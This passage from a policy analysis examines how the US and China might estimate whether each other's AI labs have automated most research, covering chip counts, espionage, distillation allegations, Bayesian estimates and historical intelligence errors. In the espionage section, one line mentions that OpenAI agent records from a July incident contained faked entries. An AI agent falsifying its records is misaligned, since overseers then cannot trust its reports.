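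Outsiders can forecast American capacity because builders need permits and power long before they install chips. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it follows the trend through 2028. Washington can see less of China's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters up to 2030 because it had too little information, and it treats its data on existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

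### What a building can and cannot show

An analyst can use the electricity a data center can draw to estimate how many chips it can run. A site that can draw 100 megawatts, for example, can run 50,000 chips if each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts. Those chips would provide 125,000 H100-equivalents if they were Nvidia B200s, but only about 38,000 if they were Huawei 910Cs. The estimate of computing power therefore varies more than threefold with the type of chip, which a satellite image of the roof won't show.

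Knowing the chip type matters more for Chinese sites, which might contain Huawei chips, licensed Nvidia chips or smuggled ones. Epoch AI has studied one site where the type is known, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips. It estimated the site's AI computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The comparison covers only these two sites, and China could spread its chips over many smaller ones.

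It is even harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. A research agent and a customer's chatbot both involve a model reading and writing text, so they can run on the same chips and draw similar amounts of power. A large training run looks different in principle, because thousands of chips work in step and their power use rises and falls together. But an operator can smooth those swings with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work.

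Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered whether inspectors could classify a data center's work by its power consumption. They thought this would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the inspectors, but might become feasible if the inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

### From chips to research agents: a worked example

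Suppose an analyst in Washington wants to know how many AI research agents China could run. The first line of the table is ChinaTalk's estimate. The percentages and the number of agents per chip are illustrative, because no public source gives them for China.

| Step | Assumption (range) | Running estimate | Running range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, imported or rented | ChinaTalk's total | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |
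| Chips installed and working | 80% (65% to 95%) | 2.2 million | 1.3 to 3.8 million | 2.9 |
| Computing power delivered | 70% of the paper figure (50% to 90%) | 1.6 million | 860,000 to 2.9 million | 3.3 |
| Share spent on AI research | 20% (10% to 40%) | 310,000 | 125,000 to 790,000 | 6 |
| Share of research compute used by agents | 12% (4% to 36%) | 38,000 | 9,000 to 160,000 | 18 |
| Agents per H100-equivalent | 10 (3 to 30) | 380,000 agents | 60,000 to 2.4 million | 39 |

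The running ranges assume that the errors are independent and so partly cancel out. If every assumption were wrong in the same direction, the final range would be far wider.

Some chips are not in service because they are faulty, in transit or waiting for a building. Smuggled chips may be hard to keep running, since Nvidia doesn't service them. Working chips fall short of their rated speed, and Epoch AI thinks the shortfall is larger for Huawei's chips because their software is less mature. The 20% figure for research would be right if AI developers used half of the country's computing power and devoted two-fifths of that half to research.

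The example uses a US figure for the share used by agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took up about 12% of Anthropic's research compute between July 13 and 20. That figure may include experiments that agents launched as well as the agents themselves, and a Chinese company's share could be very different.

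The last step depends on the model, because a chip can run more agents on a smaller one. Suppose the agents run on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 200 billion in total. An H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If it achieves 5% of its theoretical speed, it processes about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents at 50 tokens a second each.

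Most of the error comes from the last three steps. The top of the final range is about 39 times the bottom. If Washington knew exactly how many chips China had, the ratio would still be about 35. If it knew only the share of research compute that agents used, a figure from inside the companies, the ratio would fall to 19.

Beijing already has that figure for one American company, because Anthropic published it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track, and says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures. For now, the figure covers one week and comes from the company itself.

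Even a good estimate of the number of agents would measure only capacity, since it wouldn't show how much of the research they do.

### What Anthropic's training figures show

Counting chips can also mislead an analyst about how a company makes progress. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. Some of the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

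For a company of Anthropic's size, 10^26 operations is not very much. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would take about two months to perform them, and the 2.3 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic might have rented in the third quarter could do it in less than a day and a half. An outsider who knew the company's total computing power almost exactly would still have little idea how much went into any one model.

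McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. This is a serious problem for analysts who rely on chip counts, because successful research automation could make models improve faster than those counts would predict. An analyst who overestimates the computing power used to train the models will attribute too much of the improvement to chips and too little to research.

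backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more. Both points are fair. The figures don't show that anyone can build a frontier model cheaply, since Anthropic needed a great deal of research compute to find its methods. They do make training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do, which also affects any trigger based on a compute threshold.

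*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes a more direct measure of progress, a curve showing how well successive Anthropic models predicted text before the later stages of training. OpenAI had released its own version of the curve a month earlier, so an analyst in Beijing can now compare the two companies without counting chips.

### Finding undeclared sites

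A government that wanted to break an agreement could run its agents in an undeclared data center. Such sites may be hard to find, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding them. Few companies make advanced chips, which leaves fewer places to watch. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a hidden project wouldn't need one enormous building. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitors may have to keep track of sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, such a site would draw about 10 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

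Counting chips can reveal a hidden cluster only if the count is accurate enough for missing chips to stand out. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, well within the margin of error. Beijing would also have trouble finding a cluster of that size in the United States. In April, Epoch AI removed a million H100-equivalents from its total, enough to fill 20 of them. American permits and utility filings would make a secret commercial site harder to build, but a government project might avoid publishing them.

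Scher and Thiergart think it would help to start with a full inventory of chips and monitor them from then on. That would require inspections or devices on the chips, and therefore the other country's consent. The inventory would also miss chips already smuggled in, unless the receiving country declared them.

IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation. Arms control negotiators call such methods national technical means, and satellites are the classic example. Washington could begin without a treaty, and anything it learned about Chinese sites would help it judge any later Chinese declaration. Better satellite coverage could reveal more buildings and improve estimates of their power use. But finding out whether the chips inside serve customers or run research agents would probably still require access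 that only the other side could grant.

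## Judging what espionage adds

A government that cannot learn through agreements what happens inside a rival's laboratories may spy on them. Each of the main kinds of intelligence collection could reveal something that papers, released models and public accounts leave out.

| Kind of collection | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Whether people still choose the experiments; plans that nobody has written down | One person usually knows one team, and may exaggerate |
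| Intercepted communications | Results and release dates that staff discuss; what executives tell officials | Remarks lack context, and executives boast in private too |
| Network intrusion | Scores of unreleased models; records of how the company divides its computing power | Records go out of date, and may be wrong or planted |

One internal document could be more informative than years of public evidence. A launch schedule, for example, would show how long one company holds finished models before releasing them.

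Stolen records also contain the company's mistakes. A spy who copied OpenAI's agent records from the July incident would have copied the faked entries too.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files in May 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

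In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* says the trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

On August 20, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding intended to give it secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government." Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for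 stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment company, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the department did not have to show that Ding worked for Beijing.

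The court record therefore establishes a large theft for commercial gain, which is less than some American accounts claimed. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts and that Ding had meant to benefit China's national AI program (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Four months later, the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. An intelligence analyst may still suspect a state link, since a criminal court requires much more certainty than an intelligence estimate does.

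Ding took material about Google's chips, networking and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Those files could help someone build a data center, but they have little to do with research automation. They also date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents did much research at any company.

### What companies and agencies allege about distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

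Both companies alleged misuse of a product they sell, which is different from breaking into a laboratory. They also have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it presented the campaigns as another reason for those controls.

American agencies made broader allegations on September 8. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. It says they pursued this "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

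The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core, but the published figures don't show whether that is right. The agencies reported "billions of tokens" across six companies. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If it had copied ten billion, for example, that would be less than a thousandth of the total. Even a small amount can matter a great deal, because developers use worked solutions late in training to teach particular skills.

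The agencies also say DeepSeek did the copying for its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Either the list or the period must be wrong.

Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless but defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, objected that the advisory contained no evidence and cited the ministry's claim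 in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

### Why a copied model is weak evidence of automated research

If a Chinese company trains on Claude's answers, its next model may improve sharply because of Anthropic's research. An analyst who sees only the improvement could mistake it for a sign that the Chinese company has automated its own research.

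In the earlier example, a sharp rise in a rival's pace had a likelihood ratio of 2, because it had a 60% chance of occurring with automation and a 30% chance without it. Large-scale copying by the rival would make a sharp rise more likely even without automation. If it raised the 30% to 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and a sharp rise would be almost useless as evidence of automation.

Mahmood argued that copying explains why Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind American ones, since independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. A lasting shortage of chips would also produce that pattern, as would a habit of adopting American methods once they become known.

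Attempts to stop the copying may provide a better test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies blocked most copying and Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, that would be evidence of strong research in China, whether by people or AI systems.

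Copying doesn't rule out automation either. Anthropic found that the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which engineering work in AI research also requires. A laboratory that copies these skills can use the resulting model in its own research. The American agencies also said that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for internal software development. That allegation bears on research automation more directly than any count of copied answers, because it concerns how the staff work. But it shows only that AI helped with the coding, and MiniMax had already claimed much more in public.

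The campaigns also exposed the Chinese companies to American observers. Anthropic reported that it had traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and had watched MiniMax collect data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had warned developers about a related risk, leaks from grey-market services that resell foreign models. If Chinese researchers use American models for part of their work, American companies may hold records of the tasks those researchers give to AI. The US government could learn from those records without recruiting anyone in China.

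### Warnings and rumours of deeper theft

The most alarming claims are about theft of the models themselves. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, concluded that Chinese spies could steal from or sabotage any of the leading AI data centers. The firm had spoken with security officials and data center operators, who told it of one attack that stole intellectual property from a leading company's site. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* names neither the company nor the attacker.

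OpenAI answered that the report's claims about the company's security seemed outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that many problems remained. He reasoned that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. This is a good reason to think theft is possible, but it doesn't show that any has happened.

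Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. His source was the same Gladstone report, so his testimony and the report count as one piece of hearsay. He also cited OpenAI's 2024 account of a Chinese hacking group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, which is evidence only of an attempt.

Beijing could learn much more about American progress from stolen weights. Its institutes could test an unreleased American model as thoroughly as CAISI tests a Chinese model it has downloaded, although they still wouldn't know how the company's researchers used it. The distillation campaigns are modest evidence that Chinese companies don't have such weights, because a company that had them could generate all the training data it wanted on its own chips, where Anthropic couldn't see it. But Chinese intelligence might have stolen weights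 that it hasn't shared with companies.

Other warnings concern recruitment. Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI and its counterparts in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using professional networking sites to recruit people. The agencies described the targets as government and military staff and anyone else with "access to classified or privileged information", which could include employees of AI companies. Tromblay (2025), writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage in general.

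### What is public about American collection

American intelligence agencies disclose almost nothing about what they collect on Chinese AI companies. IFP has proposed that the NSA, CIA and FBI devote more effort to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and chip companies. It wants one joint organisation for Chinese technology, with staff from the agencies working in the same place under common leadership. Analysts across the agencies would have access to all the raw intelligence and help from outside AI specialists in interpreting it. Their job would include warning senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk or China was breaking its commitments. IFP seems to find the present effort inadequate, but its proposal can't show what the agencies already do in secret.

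On October 4, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The public evidence points mostly to domestic work, though an analyst in Beijing might read the appointment as a sign that Washington plans to spy more on Chinese laboratories. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office among the members, along with the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a role in broad domestic technology and economic policy. Two weeks after the appointment, the group was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

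Clayton's two jobs could still affect how the United States judges China's progress. Secret findings may reach policymakers faster when one official oversees both the intelligence agencies and AI policy. But he also leads an effort to keep America ahead, and analysts may hesitate to send him an estimate that undermines it.

The government's public assessments are little help. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The agencies warned that distillation was making Chinese development significantly faster and cheaper. Both claims could be true, but neither is an estimate of how much AI research Chinese companies have automated.

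China also accuses others of spying. In May 2026 the Ministry of State Security said that foreign spy agencies were targeting core Chinese sectors, including AI, according to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* (2026). Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026) reports that the ministry said in June that foreign agencies were recruiting people in China online and paying them to take photographs or collect data at military and technology exhibitions. The article doesn't name the countries involved.

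These statements deserve the same treatment as the American advisory, because each comes from a security service that has a reason to keep its public alert, and outsiders can't check them. The Chinese claims are plausible, since IFP openly recommends collecting intelligence on Chinese laboratories and the CIA advertises for Chinese informants. In February the CIA published a Chinese-language recruitment video aimed at military officers, not AI researchers, and Beijing promised "all necessary measures" against foreign espionage, according to AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026).

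Some Chinese warnings are about American technology and do not allege spying. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

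### Whether China sees more by these means

One argument that China sees more is that American AI companies are large commercial businesses with international staff, outside contractors and cloud partners, so many people know something worth stealing. Mahmood adds that China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, which he thinks leaves Chinese researchers in America little choice. But a legal duty doesn't show how often Chinese intelligence makes such demands, or how many people comply.

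Foreign intelligence services probably find it harder to recruit or place sources in Chinese laboratories than in American ones. Beijing reportedly controls the travel of leading researchers, its security ministry warns the public about foreign recruiters, and few foreigners work in these companies. American spy networks in China have also suffered heavy losses before. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

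The United States may make up for this with technical collection. In 2014 The New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had got into the servers at Huawei's headquarters and monitored its executives' communications. That operation is weak evidence that the NSA can reach DeepSeek or Moonshot now, because Chinese companies have had more than a decade to learn from the leak.

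The public record also makes the two sides look more different than they may be. American prosecutors try most cases in open court, and American companies publish their accusations. China usually tries espionage cases behind closed doors. Even if both countries spied equally, outsiders would read far more about Chinese spying. They would also read mostly about clumsy spies, since skilled ones are less likely to appear in court. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, for example, quotes Chhabria calling Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

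China probably has the better chance of learning from human sources, but it is unclear whether it sees more overall, because American technical collection could be worth more than a handful of informants. None of these public cases shows either government obtaining figures on how a rival laboratory divides research between people and AI.

### Why secret evidence is hard to use

Suppose an agreement obliges both countries to act once AI systems lead most research at any company, and Washington secretly obtains the minutes of a meeting in Beijing. The minutes record that six managers agreed to let AI agents choose most of their experiments. If Washington shows the minutes to the Chinese government, investigators looking for the leak will have only a few people and computers to check, and the source may go to prison. If Washington describes the minutes without showing them, the Chinese government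 can call the accusation groundless, much as it did in September.

Governments have sometimes persuaded others by showing them secret evidence. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The photographs put no informant in danger and let other countries see the missiles for themselves, but research automation involves nothing as easy to photograph.

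Secrecy can also make a false alarm harder to correct. If the minutes came from a single team and Washington wrongly took them to describe the whole company, Chinese officials could correct the mistake only if they knew what Washington had read. Secret evidence may still help a government decide which questions to ask or which site to inspect. How much secret evidence a government should need before it acts alone is a separate problem.

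### When the target plants false signs

A company that suspects spying can feed the spies false information. IFP recommends operations to "track and mislead" industrial espionage against American AI companies. In the September advisory, the agencies told companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers so that the copied material is less useful. The agencies added that Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures.

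This advice could also distort honest measurement. A Chinese institute testing an American model may have to send it thousands of systematic questions, which can look much like distillation. If the company responds with slightly worse answers, the institute will underestimate the model, and Beijing may conclude that the Americans are less advanced than they are.

Even a small chance of deception can greatly weaken the evidence a secret document provides. Suppose an analyst expects to obtain a memo stating that AI leads most of a laboratory's research in 40% of cases where that is true, and in 2% of cases where it isn't, because staff sometimes exaggerate. The memo is then very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose a laboratory where the claim is false would plant such a memo 10% of the time, perhaps to attract investment or to strengthen its government's hand in negotiations.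 The chance of obtaining the memo when its claim is false rises from 2% to 12%, and the ratio falls to about 3.

Under an agreement, a country would more often want to look less advanced than it is. A laboratory that had crossed the milestone could plant a memo for spies to find, saying that people still choose every experiment, and a rival that trusted the memo would miss the crossing. Faking a memo costs almost nothing, while faking the electricity use of a large data center would take power and equipment. Analysts should therefore trust a stolen document more when it fits evidence that would be expensive to fake.

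## Combining the evidence into an estimate

An analyst who has tested the rival's models, read what its companies publish and counted its chips has several clues of unequal strength, but a minister wants one answer. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine the clues. The analyst starts with a probability that the rival has crossed the milestone, then uses the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence to adjust that probability.

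The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% means one chance for and four against, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Statisticians call the odds before the new evidence the prior odds, and the odds after it the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

To turn odds back into a probability, the analyst divides the odds by one plus the odds. Odds of 3, for instance, give 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

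### The same calculation in Washington and Beijing

Suppose the milestone is "AI systems lead most research projects at one or more of the rival's companies", and each government starts with a 20% estimate that its rival has reached it. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI. If each of seven developers had an independent 3% chance of having reached the milestone, the chance that at least one had would be about 19%, so 20% for the whole country is less cautious than it sounds.

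All the numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured these ratios.

| | Washington, judging China | Beijing, judging the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability (odds) | 20% (0.25) | 20% (0.25) |
| Released models | × 3 | not used |
| Company disclosures | not used | × 8 |
| Executives' statements | not used | × 2 |
| Chips | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| All ratios multiplied | 4.5 | 24 |
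| Posterior odds | 1.125 | 6 |
| Posterior probability | about 53% | about 86% |

A ratio of 8 for company disclosures could mean that American companies would have a 40% chance of publishing figures like the ones Beijing has read if one of them had crossed, and a 5% chance if none had. For released models, those chances might be 60% and 20%. Chips get a ratio of only 1.5 because companies buy them for many reasons. The example is simplified, since Beijing can also test the public versions of American models, and Washington can read Chinese listing documents.

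Even if both countries were at exactly the same stage, Beijing would be fairly confident and Washington would be near 50 percent, so Beijing's higher figure doesn't mean that American research is more automated.

All the evidence in the table raises the probability of a crossing, but other evidence can lower it. If strong models appear in 60% of cases with a crossing and 20% without, weak models appear in 40% of cases with a crossing and 80% without, a ratio of 0.5. Weak Chinese models would therefore lower Washington's estimate to about 16%, even with the same evidence on chips.

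The starting estimate matters more for Washington because its evidence is weaker and does less to narrow disagreement. If its analysts started with estimates between 10% and 40%, they would end between 33% and 75%. Beijing's analysts, starting from the same range, would end between 73% and 94%.

### Evidence that counts twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence don't overlap, and executives' statements overlap with company disclosures. For example, OpenAI might publish a figure for how much work its agents do, and its chief executive might repeat it in an interview. Among companies that have published such figures, executives might talk up automation in 90% of cases where the milestone has been crossed and 75% of cases where it hasn't. The ratio for their statements would then be 1.2 instead of 2, and Beijing's estimate would fall from 86% to about 78%. If executives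 only repeated the published figures, their statements would add no information and the estimate would be 75%.

Overlap is harder to notice when the same information arrives by different routes. A newspaper story, an embassy report and an intercepted conversation may all come from one engineer's remark. If that remark warrants a likelihood ratio of 3, it should raise a 20% estimate to 43%. An analyst who counted it three times would get 87%. Analysts can avoid this error by tracing each report to its origin, which can be difficult when a newspaper protects its source or one intelligence agency won't tell another where it got its information.

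Washington's two sources overlap in a different way, because extra chips help a company build better models whether or not it has automated its research. An analyst who already believes China has many chips should find a strong Chinese model less surprising and give it a ratio below 3.

### If Chinese companies stop releasing models

If China released no models, the United States would have only the evidence on chips, and its estimate would fall from 53% to about 27%. An official might take the drop as good news, although nothing inside China's laboratories would have changed.

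The silence could itself be evidence, because a company with an automated laboratory has a reason to keep its best models to itself. Suppose releases would stop in 60% of cases with a crossing and in 30% without one. The silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and Washington's estimate would rise from 27% to 43%. But if Beijing had stopped all releases to protect an export advantage, the silence would be almost no evidence about automation, and the estimate should stay at about 27%. Washington would therefore have to find out why the releases had stopped before deciding whether to raise its estimate.

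By the same reasoning, continued releases are mild evidence against a crossing. On these numbers the likelihood ratio is 40% ÷ 70%, or about 0.57, which would lower the original 53% to 39%. This kind of evidence is easy to forget because nothing happens to draw attention to it.

### What nine months of delay does

Evidence can easily be nine months old. A company might keep a model to itself for five months, a foreign institute might need two more to obtain and test it, and the results might take another two to reach a minister. METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for models' time horizons. At that rate, time horizons double two and a half times in nine months, so the rival's newest models could have time horizons about 5.7 times as long as that of the model in the report.

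Governments can shorten part of this delay. Remler found that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out and after the technical work was complete. He wants assessments within 72 hours of a release. That would shorten the last two stages in the example, but not the five months when only the company had the model.

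Delay also changes the probability. If all of Washington's evidence is nine months old, 53% is the chance that China had crossed the milestone nine months ago. If a country that hasn't crossed has a 5% chance of doing so each month, the chance that China has crossed by now is about 70%. It would be 61% with a monthly chance of 2%, and 82% with a monthly chance of 10%. Beijing's estimate would barely change if its evidence were a month old. Washington could therefore end up almost as confident as Beijing, but much of its confidence would come from an assumption about the pace of progress rather than from observing China.

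### The missile gap

American intelligence has badly overestimated a secretive rival before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach another continent, then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. Late that year, American analysts projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned them out "like sausages", and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

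As late as June 1961, American intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

The analysts were right about the technology but wrong to treat what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it had built. Khrushchev's boasts deserved a likelihood ratio close to 1, since he had every reason to make them whether or not he had the missiles. The estimates also tended to suit the interests of the people making them. In 1961 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for a higher estimate, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only a few.

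Analysts could have given more weight to what they didn't find. American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, and the photographs showed hardly any sign of deployed missiles. If each of 20 missile sites had, say, an independent 15% chance of appearing in the photographs, the chance of missing all of them would have been only about 4%. Some argued at the time that the Soviets might have put their sites where the planes hadn't flown.

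Satellites eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, because missile sites are large and outdoors. Photographs could not correct an overestimate of research automation in the same way. An analyst who goes from "China has enough chips to run 380,000 research agents" to "China is running 380,000 research agents" repeats the 1957 mistake of assuming that a country is doing all it could do, and might not discover the error for years.

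### Who saw DeepSeek coming

DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025 showed that many Americans had made the opposite error and underestimated how close a Chinese company was to the frontier. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment".

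Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate was therefore about right. But OpenAI executive Katrina Mulligan said the company hadn't expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to match it.

Some people had noticed DeepSeek much earlier. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites several articles by SemiAnalysis and profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised. This suggests the information didn't reach them, although outsiders can't know what the classified reports contained.

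The right signs are easy to pick out afterwards. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* lists several, including the national "high-tech enterprise" status that a company affiliated with DeepSeek received in 2020 and again in 2023. But 8,463 companies in the same province received that status in 2020 alone, so the status could hardly have singled out DeepSeek. A better sign was that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had put more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) into two AI computing clusters by 2021, which few hedge funds would do without serious plans for AI.

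The prior was probably a bigger problem than the evidence. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) blames a belief in some American circles that China could imitate but not innovate. Given evidence as strong as Beijing's in the worked example, an analyst who started with a 2% chance of a Chinese breakthrough would reach 33%, while one who started at 20% would reach 86%.

China can be surprised too, despite how much American companies publish. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China described Anthropic's Mythos model as a "reverse DeepSeek".

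A surprise can also lead analysts to overcorrect. Americans underestimated Soviet rocketry before Sputnik, then overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the "missile gap" scare. After DeepSeek, American analysts who don't want to be surprised again may give Chinese announcements too much weight.

### How sure a government needs to be

Whether 53% is enough depends on what the government plans to do. Acting makes sense when the expected harm of ignoring a real crossing is greater than the expected harm of acting on a false alarm. This gives a minimum confidence:

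confidence needed = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

The table sets the harm of a miss at 1, and the other harms are again illustrative. A government that feared a rival's lead more would accept lower thresholds.

| Action | Harm if it is a false alarm | Confidence needed | Washington at 53% | Beijing at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the other government a question | 0.1 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
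| Put more analysts and satellites on the subject | 0.25 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Accuse the rival in public | 3 | 75% | No | Yes |
| Suspend its own obligations under an agreement | 4 | 80% | No | Yes |
| Launch a military strike | 100 | 99% | No | No |

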